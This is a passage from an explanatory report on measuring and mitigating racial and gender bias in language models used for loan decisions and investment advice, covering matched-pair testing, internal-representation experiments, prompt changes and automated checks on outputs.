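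Repeated testing can let a biased model pass even if no one intends it. Suppose a language model has a real gap of 4 percentage points, the test has a standard error of 2 points, and the developer accepts any measured gap under 2 points. The model then has a 16% chance of passing a test by luck. If it fails, the developer might reasonably reword the prompt, replace some ambiguous names or drop answers that were hard to read, and test again on new cases. Even if these changes have no effect, the model has an 82% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. The developer will probably believe that the last change fixed the problem.

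The equivalence test described earlier would prevent this mistake. With a standard error of 2 points, the confidence interval is too wide to fit within a 2-point margin, so the model could never pass. A larger test could still be misleading if the developer kept changing what it measured. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that choices about how to evaluate a model can greatly change the same model's fairness score.

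Some developers may deliberately report only the measures on which a system looks fair and suppress the rest. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes this practice, and its main example is COMPAS, a tool for judging whether defendants awaiting trial are dangerous. After the news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black people, its developer defended it with a different measure of fairness. The example is debatable because equal error rates and calibration can conflict even when everyone is honest. It is legitimate for a developer to choose one standard openly and give reasons for it.

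A lender usually sees only the test results a vendor decides to show. It should ask how many tests the vendor ran, which ones the model failed and what changed between them. Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance, document every analysis and give customers an easy way to test a system on their own data. The last step would help lenders most, because they would no longer depend on the vendor's choice of test.

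### Group differences inside a model that passes

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England, examines whether a model that treats applicants equally still distinguishes between them internally. As described earlier, Gemma 3 12B approved applicants with Black and White names at almost equal rates across 1,500 matched pairs.

Gemma 3 12B processes text in 48 layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers that represents the text, adjusts it and passes it to the next. For each matched pair, the researchers subtracted the numbers for the White version from those for the Black version, at the point in the text where the model gives its answer. They then averaged the differences over all N pairs:

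μₗ = (1/N) Σ (hₗ,Black − hₗ,White),

where hₗ is the list of numbers after layer l. The size of μₗ grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. The growth sounds more dramatic than it is. At both layer 24 and layer 46, the difference was about 1% of the size of the full list, so between those layers it grew roughly in step with everything else.

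#### Adding the difference back

To find out whether these differences could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied them and added them to the model's numbers while it was processing an application:

new hₗ = hₗ + α × μₗ.

Researchers took 32 approved applications with White names and pushed them toward the average for Black names. Doing this in layers 18 to 24, with α at 40, turned nearly all 32 into denials. Pushing denied applications with Black names toward the White average turned very few into approvals.

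Adding the difference in later layers had little effect, although the difference was largest there. But when the researchers added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, all 32 approvals became denials with α at only 10. They conclude that the later layers still carry information relevant to the decision, but that the model has learned not to use it. The effect may also be stronger because the difference from layer 46 is larger, so the same α makes a bigger change.

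A placebo test supports the idea that race matters here. Differences between two sets of White names, or two sets of Black names, were much smaller and changed far fewer decisions. However, multiplying a smaller difference by the same α also produces a smaller intervention, which could explain why fewer decisions changed. A stricter placebo test would scale the differences to the same size.

#### What this means for ordinary use

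The experiment shows that the model stores information associated with the race a name suggests, and that this information can change a loan decision if amplified enough. It doesn't show that the model discriminates in ordinary use. When a real application has a Black name instead of a White one, the average difference enters the calculation once, not 40 times. That difference is about 1% of the magnitude of the model's full list of numbers, so multiplying it by 40 creates a very large disturbance of about 40%. At its natural strength, the difference changed hardly any answers.

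Results from the other models make it even less certain what the push means. In Qwen2.5 14B, the push mainly changed decisions for applicants with Black names, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama 3.1 8B, it made the output incoherent before it changed decisions reliably. Information about what a name suggests also has legitimate uses, such as helping a model write to a customer in the right language.

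The finding weakens one argument for relying on a passed test, which is that the model has no information about race left to use. A new version of the model or a different prompt could lead to more use of that information. Tripathy and Buckmann recommend that regulators and developers test models' internals as well as their outputs. A lender can test the internals only of an open model, and nobody yet knows how large an internal difference should cause concern. The researchers also searched for individual components that represented race and found none, so there is no obvious part to remove.

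### Tests that exaggerate or distort bias

A test can also make a model look worse than it is, probably most often because the scenarios contain too little information. Saito and colleagues tested three models with questions, half of which gave enough information to identify the right answer. All three models leaned toward stereotypes when that information was missing, but hardly at all when it was present. Researchers had already found the same pattern in ordinary language models.

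In the loan tests described earlier, adding financial details similarly reduced most models' racial gaps in interest rates. Sparse scenarios are still useful because some loan applicants have little credit history and many people ask chatbots for advice without mentioning their income. The test should contain as much information as the model will receive in use, with the same details missing.

Unusual test formats can distort results in either direction. Tripathy and Buckmann had their models answer "A" for approve or "B" for deny. A version of Gemma 3 12B that had only been pretrained approved every application, however risky. They suspect it answered "A" because that letter is more common in text. That model would have passed any test of equal approvals, so a tester should check that approvals rise with credit scores before concluding anything from a lack of bias.

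*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 200 stereotypes. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three equivalent wordings, but they also changed in 6.3% when the same wording was sent three times, so more than half of the apparent effect of wording could be ordinary randomness. The models also had to choose an answer and explain it, and in about a third of valid responses the explanation did not match the choice. A test that forces a one-word answer may therefore misrepresent the advice a chatbot would give customers in full replies.

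### When to test again

A test result applies to the system that the lender tested, so the lender should test again if that system or the people it serves change.

- **A new model version.** Because a provider can change a hosted model without notice, a lender that uses one also needs to test at regular intervals. GPT-4 Turbo's racial gap in approvals, for example, widened within three months.
- **A new prompt.** This includes changes to the layout, the order of the fields, the answer format and the temperature. It also includes adding a fairness instruction, since some instructions that work in simple tests fail in realistic settings.
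- **A new data source.** Extra fields can introduce proxies, and a supplier that stops providing credit scores can leave the model relying more on the neighborhood. If another model summarizes the files first, a change to that model counts too.
- **A new customer group.** Expanding into another region, product or language changes which cases are borderline and which names and neighborhoods the model sees.

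To measure the effect of a new customer group, Black and colleagues trained conventional models on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The logistic regression's gap between men and women rose from 8.7 to 30.6 percentage points. Its accuracy also rose, from 82% to 92%, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have seen only an improvement.

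A matched-pair test with a thousand pairs takes only 2,000 requests, and software can rerun it whenever someone changes the prompt. Running the whole test is usually easier than deciding whether a change is big enough to need one. But the lender should replace some of the cases each time so that staff do not end up fitting the prompt to them.

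## Changing what the model is told

A lender whose model fails a matched-pair test usually can't retrain it but can change the prompt. The lender can remove details that point to an applicant's identity, add financial facts that the model would otherwise infer, or add a fairness instruction, which is text telling the model not to discriminate. Removing a detail has the most predictable effect because the model can't use information it never receives. Fairness instructions are the least predictable, and some have widened the gap between groups.

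### Removing identity details

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, an early version of their mortgage study, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) note that US lenders record applicants' race to check decisions afterward but may not use it to make them. The later comparison with real loans supports keeping race out of the prompt. Leaving it out cut GPT-4 Turbo's adjusted interest rate gap from 43 basis points to about 5.

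Bowen and colleagues found that the rates the model suggested without information on race still tracked borrowers' risk of falling behind on payments. A suggested rate one standard deviation higher went with a 5.9-point higher chance of falling behind, compared with 2.7 points for the rates lenders actually charged, measured relative to the market. The model's advantage came mostly from credit scores and largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for them.

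The mortgage prompt used by Agarwal and colleagues is an even clearer case for removal. Without the two lines about the neighborhood, both versions of each application would have been identical and received the same answer, so every gap would have been zero. A lender has no legitimate use for the neighborhood's minority share and should leave it out.

#### What the rest of the file reveals

Real files contain many weaker clues, which add up. Suppose 15% of applicants are Black, and a certain neighborhood, school and turn of phrase are each twice as common among Black applicants as among others. Any one of these clues raises the probability that an applicant is Black to 26%. All three together raise it to about 59% if they are independent. Real clues overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but removing only the name would still leave many clues to an applicant's race.

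A college's name may signal race to a model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added one line to anonymized résumés saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Several open models then favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige, but *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, by Cook and Kazinnik, gives some evidence that models connect them with race. They measured how strongly a model's internal numbers matched its representation of race at each word of a prompt. The match peaked sharply at the university's name and was close to zero elsewhere.

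Writing style is harder to remove because it is part of the same message as the customer's request. In the study of GPT-5.2's financial advice, about two-thirds of the gender difference in recommended stock holdings came from what people wrote, so deleting every mention of gender would have left most of the difference. Software could rewrite each message in a neutral style, but it might also remove a worry or goal that should affect the advice.

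#### When a useful detail is also a proxy

Some clues have a legitimate purpose. A home's location affects how much the lender could recover by selling it, so a lender that deletes the address may misjudge the risk. It can often avoid this by working out what it needs to know from the address and giving the model that information directly.

| Detail | Why a lender or adviser might need it | What to give the model instead |
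|---|---|---|
| Name | To match the file to a person | An application number |
| Address | To judge the property's value and risks | The appraised value and any flood or fire risk |
| University | To judge earning prospects | Income and time in current job |
| Customer's own wording | To learn goals and worries | Answers to direct questions about goals and risk |

The replacements are imperfect. An appraisal can undervalue a home in a minority neighborhood, and a short list of questions may miss something the customer would have mentioned. The lender still needs the identity details to compare outcomes between groups, so it should keep them somewhere the model can't see them.

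### Adding financial facts

Economists have a simple account of why more information might reduce bias. Someone judging an applicant from an incomplete file may fill the gaps with an assumption about the applicant's group:

estimate = w × (what the file shows) + (1 − w) × (assumed group average).

The weight w rises toward 1 as the file becomes more complete. If the assumed averages for two groups are 40 credit-score points apart, applicants with identical files, one from each group, will get estimates 20 points apart when w is 0.5 and 4 points apart when w is 0.9. A language model doesn't explicitly calculate this, but it may behave similarly. If it has also learned hostility toward a group, more facts may not remove the part of the gap this causes.

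*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* provides the best evidence, by comparing short and full prompts. When the prompt gave only a credit score and a stated race, changing the race changed the interest rate Command R suggested for 89% of borrowers. Adding income, debts and loan details reduced that share to 35%. The share also fell in three of the other four models, for example from 51% to 23% in Mistral 7B. It stayed about the same in Llama 3.1 70B, where the average gap widened.

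However, the extra lines in the full prompt may simply have drawn attention away from race, which was one of only two facts about the borrower in the short prompt. Adding the same number of irrelevant lines would show whether this was the reason, but the paper reports no such test. Even with the full prompt, Mistral 7B charged Black borrowers more on average across the whole range of each financial detail the researchers examined, including credit scores, which looks more like a general penalty than a guess about a missing fact.

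Richer information also narrowed but did not close the gender gap in Foltyn and Olsson's tests of investment advice. The Indian benchmark described earlier adds little evidence, since naming a customer's district made no clear difference once the ages matched.

A lender should first give the model the facts that its denial reasons refer to. Agarwal and colleagues' models could cite credit history, employment and cash without being given information about any of them. Supplying those facts would give the model a basis for its reasons, even if the approval gap stayed the same. If the lender doesn't have a fact, it can remove the matching reason from the list of denial reasons.

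Some additions to the prompt can do harm. The fuller profiles in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* included age, which US law restricts how lenders may use. Age was also one of the three details that most affected Mistral 7B's rates. Worked examples are risky too, because they show the model past decisions. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested language models on loan data from Germany, Ghana and the United States, and found that adding eight examples could create significant gaps between groups in how often creditworthy applicants were approved.

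### Telling the model to be fair

Early results for fairness instructions were encouraging. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their own company, Anthropic. They asked it 70 kinds of yes-or-no question about people, 11 of them in finance, and varied each person's age, race and gender. Their score was the difference in log odds

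log[p / (1 − p)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p is the probability of "yes" for the person described and p₀ is the probability for a 60-year-old White man. A score of 1 would turn a 50% chance into 73%. Claude 2.0 tended to favor women and people of color and to disfavor people over 60.

Telling the model that discrimination was illegal worked especially well. So did telling it that a technical quirk had forced the user to include the personal details, and asking it to decide as if they had been removed. With these instructions, the average score was about 0.15, enough to turn a 50% chance into 54%. The new answers correlated at about 92% with the original ones, so the model was still distinguishing between cases in much the same way.

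Bowen and colleagues got a similar result for mortgages with a much shorter instruction. They put "You should use no bias in making this decision" before the approval question and again before the interest rate question. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared, and its interest rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 14. Applicants with low credit scores, who had faced the largest gaps, benefited most.

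Agarwal and colleagues found nothing so consistent. They tried three instructions:

- a general one, to make fair decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and not to discriminate;
- a specific one, to use only the application's financial details and ignore the neighborhood's makeup;
- a role, in which the model was a fair lending examiner and any influence from neighborhood demographics was illegal.

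The table shows how many percentage points more often each model denied the minority-neighborhood version, averaged over the 15 combinations of state and group.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| General | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Specific | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Examiner role | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

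The specific instruction did best overall. It halved the gap in Llama 3.1 8B and reduced it in two other models, although it raised Qwen's slightly. The general instruction widened Qwen's gap by two-thirds, and the examiner role widened the gap in three of the four models. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues give the full denial rates only for prompts without an instruction, so it is unclear whether Llama's gap halved because the model approved more people in minority neighborhoods or denied more in White ones.

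#### What happened to the reasons

The general instruction also made some denial reasons vaguer. Without an instruction, the models cited "other" significantly more often for minority neighborhoods in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. That number rose to 35 with the general instruction and 29 with the examiner role, and fell to 15 with the specific instruction.

Qwen changed the most. When it had the general instruction and denied both versions of an application from a Black neighborhood in Illinois, it gave an average of 4.39 reasons for the original and 5.21 for the version with a White neighborhood. It also cited "other" in 68.1% of the originals but 41.7% of the White-neighborhood versions, so it was replacing reasons an applicant could act on with one that explains nothing. A tester who only counted reasons would miss this and might conclude that the model had become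 more lenient toward Black neighborhoods.

Even the specific instruction had a side effect. Llama 3.1 8B had shown no gap in how often it cited credit history, which was never in the prompt. With this instruction, the model cited credit history significantly more often for minority neighborhoods in 10 of 15 combinations. A lender that looked only at approvals would have seen the approval gap halve and missed the new unsupported reason.

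#### Why the two mortgage studies disagree

Bowen and colleagues stated the applicant's race, and a model can easily connect an instruction about bias with the word "Black". Connecting that instruction with a figure for minority population takes an extra step. The specific instruction explained that step, which may be why it worked better than the general one in all four models.

The position and format of the instruction may also matter. Bowen and colleagues placed it beside each question. Agarwal and colleagues put it in the system message, the opening text that sets a model's role. They acknowledge that their generic chat format could have changed how much weight the models gave it. Their prompts also lacked credit scores, so the models had less information to use if they ignored the neighborhood.

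The models are probably an important part of the explanation. GPT-4 Turbo was a leading commercial model in its time, while the other study used small open ones. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the model more directly in *RupeeBias*. They asked nine models from 2025 and 2026 what salary an Indian computer science graduate should expect, with and without one added line requesting a fair and unbiased response. They measured the average percentage difference between answers to prompts that differed only in a stated trait, such as caste, religion or disability.

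In English, the line reduced the difference in seven of the nine models. The largest reduction was in Sarvam 105B, from 46.8% to 34.9%, still a very large difference. The line made GLM 5.1 worse in both English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Every model received the same wording and cases, so whether an instruction helps or hurts can depend on the model alone.

Some of the reductions may not be reductions in bias. Sarvam's ranking of the groups changed almost completely when the researchers reworded the question, so general instability could account for much of its 46.8%. The fairness line may have made Sarvam's answers steadier without making them less stereotyped.

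### Instructions that fail in realistic prompts

An instruction can also stop working when the rest of the prompt changes. Karvonen and Marks gave models résumés that differed only in the race or gender the name suggested, along with one of four anti-bias instructions. In simple prompts the instructions seemed to work, with racial gaps in interview recommendations close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

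Adding details about Meta to the prompt raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 percentage points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed those gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

All of these gaps favored Black candidates over White ones, and similar but generally smaller gaps favored women. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing it made little difference. The anti-bias instructions themselves may have made the models overcorrect. The main comparison can't show whether they did, because every prompt in it contained such an instruction.

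Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on loans, and the direction of bias could well differ. But lenders add similar context to their prompts, such as a description of the bank or an order to approve only the strongest applicants, so a lender should test an instruction in the complete prompt it will use.

Reading the model's reasoning cannot replace that test. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning in these cases never mentioned race or gender.

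### Changing the model's internal numbers

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* argues that instructions may hide bias without removing it, and proposes changing the model's internal calculations instead. The method resembles the one in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, but the aim is to reduce bias. The researchers calculated the typical difference in the model's internal numbers between sentences about Black people and sentences about White people. They call this difference a control vector, and they added or subtracted a small multiple of it to change the model's calculations.

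This reduced the average size of the racial gap in rates by about a third across models and prompts. With the full prompt and stated race, the gap fell from 32.4 basis points to 9.5 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 14 to 3.9 in Mistral 7B, but only from 6.5 to 6.1 in Llama 3.1 8B. The reductions would probably be somewhat smaller for other borrowers, because the researchers chose the strength of each adjustment to minimize the gap on the same borrowers they used to measure it.

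The larger problem is that they adjusted only one group's applications and compared them with the other group's unadjusted ones. A lender that copied this method would need to know each applicant's race and treat the application differently because of it, which is very hard to defend under US law.

Karvonen and Marks avoided this by applying the same operation to everyone. They found the direction u that separates two groups in the model's internal numbers, and the midpoint b between the groups' average positions along it. They then replaced the model's numbers v with

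v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the applicant's position along that direction. If the average position is 6 for one group and 2 for the other, every applicant moves to 4. The model's other information stays mostly the same.

In the realistic hiring prompts, this usually reduced gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when a college was the only clue to race, even though the researchers had derived the direction from a separate set of simple examples. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B.

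This seems a more dependable safeguard than an instruction, but it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A lender has that access if it runs an open model itself. Lenders and customers who use ChatGPT or Claude can't make such changes.

### A before-and-after check

The lender can test a change to the prompt by running the same matched pairs through the old and new prompts. It should make one change at a time, starting by removing unnecessary proxies, and save some cases for a final test of the version it chooses.

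#### Approvals

Suppose the old prompt gives the results in the earlier 1,000-pair example, and the new prompt includes a fairness instruction.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Denied only as group B | 70 | 35 |
| Denied only as group A | 30 | 25 |
| Approval rate, group A | 71% | 70% |
| Approval rate, group B | 67% | 69% |
| Gap | 4 points | 1 point |

For each pair, the lender subtracts the gap under the new prompt from the gap under the old one, then averages the differences across pairs. The average improvement is 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 5.5 if the results under the two prompts are unrelated, so the instruction seems to have helped. But the 90% interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.3 to 2.3 points, which extends beyond the 2-point margin used earlier, so the lender needs to test more pairs before it can pass the new prompt.

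Each group's approval rate matters as much as the gap. If the rates had fallen to 62% and 61%, the gap would also be 1 point, but the lender would have narrowed it by refusing more people in both groups.

#### Reasons

The lender should compare reasons only for pairs that the model denied in both versions and under both prompts. For each group, it should count how many reasons the model gives, how often it cites each one, and how often it cites something the file contains no information about. A wider gap between groups in how often the model cites "other" or an unsupported reason should count as a failure, even if the approval gap has closed.

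#### Accuracy

The best accuracy check is to run past loans with known outcomes through both prompts and compare how well the recommendations separate borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, overall and within each group. Those records cover only people who got loans, so the lender should also confirm that approval rates still rise with credit scores among all applicants.

Agreement with past decisions is a weaker check. In the 2024 version of their study, Bowen and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo's approvals matched the real lenders' decisions for 92.3% of applications. Even two reviewers who each approved 92% of applications at random would agree on about 85% of them. Past decisions may also be biased, so a successful safeguard could reduce agreement.

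A lender without repayment data can calculate the correlation between the old and new recommendations, as Tamkin and colleagues did. It should also compare the average approval rates, because a prompt that lowered every applicant's chance of approval by the same amount would leave the correlation at 100%. It should then read the files of applicants whose recommendation changed. If the model now refuses many applicants with strong finances, the lender should go back to the old prompt and try a different change.

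## Automated checks on the output

Even a good prompt leaves some bad recommendations. Software can inspect each one before an underwriter or customer sees it, then block, correct or flag it. Four checks suit lending and advice:

- rejecting denial reasons that the application does not support;
- keeping investment advice within numerical limits;
- rerunning a case with the identity cue swapped;
- confining the language model to extracting facts for a conventional credit model.

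The evidence for all four comes from experiments. No published study seems to have measured any of them on a lender's live applications.

### Rejecting unsupported reasons

The simplest check uses a list of the evidence each denial reason requires. "Credit history", for example, might require a credit report that shows a missed payment or a score below the lender's minimum. If the applicant's file has no credit report, the software rejects the reason. This check would have caught every mention of credit history and insufficient cash in the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. The software should always reject "other", since nothing in a file could support it.

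When a reason for a refusal fails a check, the software should withhold the refusal as well as the reason. If it only asks for another reason, the model can usually find an acceptable one in the applicant's file, and the refusal will look better without being fairer.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, propose a stricter check for systems in which a credit model decides and a language model only writes the explanation. Software can use the credit model's breakdown of how much each factor raised or lowered the estimated risk to check that the explanation names only factors the language model received, gets their direction right and includes the largest one. Leaving out a major factor can also be a legal problem, because US lenders using scoring systems may not omit a principal reason for a refusal (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation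 Faithfulness*, 2026).

In the one case that Pratama and Tseng audited, a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model estimated a 94% chance of default, mostly because of the size of the loan. The language model's explanation omitted the loan's size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and purpose for borrowing, all of which had lowered the estimate. The explanation failed all three parts of the check, but a single case from a small model doesn't show how common such failures are. The breakdown of how much each factor contributed to the estimate can also be unreliable. The top factor under one standard method of calculating it ranked eleventh under another.

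If the language model makes the decision itself, there is no breakdown of the decision, and software can only compare the stated reasons with the file. This check misses true reasons that the model cites selectively. Suppose a loan is large relative to the home's value, and the model cites collateral only when the home is in a minority neighborhood. The file supports the reason, so it passes the check. The check also misses any factor that influenced the decision but is missing from the stated reasons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in its written reasoning, and loan approval is one of its three tasks.

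*Pramana* (2026) proposes linking each denial reason to a source fact, so that a customer or regulator could rerun the verification. That would make unsupported reasons easier to find, but it wouldn't show whether the reasons given were selective or incomplete.

#### True reasons that don't help the applicant

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applied for US public housing. The family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone made it ineligible. Gemma 4 12B explained the refusal by citing only the assets. The explanation was true, but a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again.

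The study scored 141,750 explanations from 20 models, using rules for public housing, food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. When several reasons applied, 37% of the explanations that fully stated a true reason cited nothing the person could change to reverse the refusal. Checking whether the reasons were true did no better than chance at finding the unhelpful explanations. But when GPT-6 Luna judged whether acting on an explanation would succeed, it rated a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one about 97% of the time.

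None of these cases involved loans, but a lender with a credit model can run the same kind of test directly by improving the facts cited in the refusal and scoring the application again. The lender should compare the results between groups, because a group that gets less complete reasons will have to reapply more often.

### Keeping advice within numerical limits

Investment advice has no denial reasons to check, but software can check its numbers. Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *BiasMix-Finance*, asked language models to divide a customer's money among 16 exchange-traded funds, which are funds that people buy and sell like shares. Each customer had one of three risk profiles, with these upper limits:

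| Profile | Yearly volatility | Average fee | Concentration | Largest fund | Largest sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 6% | 0.20% | 0.12 | 25% | 30% |
| Moderate | 10% | 0.30% | 0.18 | 35% | 40% |
| Aggressive | 14% | 0.40% | 0.25 | 45% | 50% |

Volatility measures how much a portfolio's returns vary. Concentration is the sum of each holding's squared share of the portfolio, so four equal holdings give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25.

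Each prompt also pushed the models toward one of eight investing errors. Five were enthusiasm for technology, energy, gold, small companies or emerging markets. The other three were buying only US stocks, staying with a default choice and ignoring fees. Three profiles, eight errors and three repetitions made 72 scenarios. The researchers used 51 of these to develop and check their setup, and the other 21 for the final test.

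The test covered three models and three methods. In each run, the model answered directly, criticized and revised its own draft, or produced five drafts from which software picked the one closest to the limits. The table shows how often the final draft still broke at least one limit.

| Model | Direct answer | Self-critique | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.7% | 61.9% | 47.6% |
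| GPT-5 nano | 81.0% | 81.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.2% | 57.1% | 52.4% |

Software then repaired the drafts, and none of the 189 final portfolios broke a limit.

The failure rates were high partly because the limits were strict. Every draft for a conservative customer failed, and these drafts made up about half of all failures. A concentration of 0.12 requires at least nine funds, and the 25% limit applied even to a broad US bond fund. One failing draft put 60% in that fund, which is not reckless for a cautious investor.

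#### How the repair works

The software looks for the portfolio closest to the draft that satisfies every limit. If w₀ is the draft and C is the set of portfolios within the limits, the repaired portfolio is

w* = the w in C that minimizes Σ(wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)².

(The researchers also added a small penalty for volatility.) The size of the correction is the distance

D = √Σ(w*ᵢ − w₀ᵢ)².

Suppose a draft puts 70%, 20% and 10% in three funds, and the only limit is 45% in any one fund. The software has to move 25 percentage points out of the largest fund. Dividing them equally between the other two keeps the sum of squares smallest, so the result is 45%, 32.5% and 22.5%. The distance is

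D = √(0.25² + 0.125² + 0.125²) ≈ 0.31.

The closest portfolio isn't necessarily the most suitable one. The repair more than doubles the smallest holding, which would be a poor result if the model had kept that holding small because the fund was risky. A volatility limit might prevent this, but only if the change pushed the whole portfolio over the limit.

In the test, the median distance was 0.066, equivalent to moving 4.7% of the customer's money from one fund to another. That figure includes the third of drafts that needed no repair. For conservative customers, the corrections were roughly 0.22 to 0.46, equivalent to moving 16% to 33% of the money.

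The repair method guarantees a portfolio with no violations whenever some portfolio can satisfy all the limits. The absence of violations after repair therefore shows only that the software worked and that the models returned readable answers. The researchers did not measure investment returns, taxes or trading costs, and they did not involve real customers or advisers.

#### Unequal advice within the limits

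Kukreja and colleagues induced investing errors rather than group bias, so their results don't show whether the repair makes advice to men and women more equal. If a model recommends 60% in stocks to a man and 54% to an otherwise identical woman, and both portfolios satisfy every limit, the software accepts both without correcting the difference.

Correcting a draft to meet a limit can close a gap by accident. If the draft puts 70% in one fund for the man and 60% for the woman, a 45% limit brings both down to 45%. But limits can also create a gap. If a model or adviser classes the woman as conservative and the man as moderate, the software will limit her portfolio to 6% volatility and his to 10%. The firm should therefore test how it assigns risk profiles as well as the advice that follows.

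### Rerunning the case with the identity cue swapped

A swapped-identity check applies the matched-pair method to a live case. In the example above, the software would change "woman" to "man", send the request again and get 60% in stocks instead of 54%. It could then flag the six-point difference before the customer saw the advice.

This check covers whatever prompt is in use that day, unlike a test done before launch. That matters because a model that tested well can make biased decisions after a small change to its prompt. The model in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* treated applicants with Black and White names almost equally until the prompt was changed to favor "social credibility". It then approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names, although the prompt never mentioned race.

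#### Telling bias from noise

The main difficulty is that a model's answers also vary for other reasons. For repeated runs of one customer's message, GPT-5.2's recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The difference between two single answers then has a standard deviation of about 9.2 points, so a six-point gap could easily be chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a real six-point gap, the software would need

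n = 7.84 × 9.2² / 6² ≈ 18.4,

or 19 runs of each version. A gap of 1.8 points, the average that Foltyn and Olsson found across 33 models, would take about 205 runs of each version for one customer. It is far more practical to run one pair for each of 205 customers and average the differences. The check can therefore catch large gaps in individual cases, but small ones only across many customers.

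Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness but not the model's sensitivity to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence and kept the gender the same, it changed 14.1% of its answers. A lender that saw only the first figure might wrongly attribute the changes to gender. The software should therefore also run a reworded version of the case and compare the two effects.

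Basu and Chakraborty's *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) provides the closest thing to measured results for lending. They ran invented cases in ten fields through 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Changing identity details such as the applicant's name altered none of about 110 loan decisions, although the true rate could be as high as 3.4%. It altered 4.7% of investment recommendations, about the same share as trivial edits to the wording did (roughly 5%). If a lender's model behaved like these, most flags from a live check would be false alarms.

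#### Correcting the decision automatically

Software could also correct a decision that changes after a swap. Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGuard*, tested this on conventional prediction models. When changing a person's recorded group reversed the prediction, their software created similar artificial people from the other group and calculated

final estimate = ½ × (original estimate + average estimate for the artificial people).

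If a model gave a woman a 45% chance of repaying and gave artificial profiles of similar men 61% on average, her final estimate would be 53%, midway between the two. With a cutoff of 50%, she would now get the loan. The method improved a measure of equal error rates by 31% and reduced accuracy by only 0.09%.

It remains a proposal for language models because the experiments did not include any. It also uses each person's recorded group to make the decision, which raises the legal problem discussed earlier.

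#### Proxies that stay in both versions

The software changes only the cues it is set to change. Suppose the man and woman in the earlier example wrote their own messages, and four points of the six-point gap came from her wording. Changing the label on her message from "woman" to "man" would raise her recommended share in stocks from 54% to 56%. The software would report a gap of two points and miss the other four, because her wording is the same in both versions.

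In the study of GPT-5.2's advice, swapping the gender label would have exposed only about a third of the gender difference in recommended stock holdings. Similarly, swapping only a loan applicant's name would miss a penalty based on the minority share of the neighborhood's population, so the lender also has to swap or remove such proxies.

### Confining the model to extracting facts

The last approach takes the loan decision away from the language model. The model reads payslips, bank statements and letters, and fills in fixed fields such as income and months in the current job. A credit model that the lender has separately validated on past loans then makes the recommendation. This may improve accuracy, since *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* notes that language models usually predict credit risk from tables of data less well than established models. The credit model also gives the lender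 a score breakdown to check denial reasons against.

Basu and Chakraborty tested a simple setup in which nine language models extracted facts and a fixed rule made the decision. They measured how often an irrelevant change to a case altered the outcome.

| Model | Model decides | Model extracts, rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
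| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

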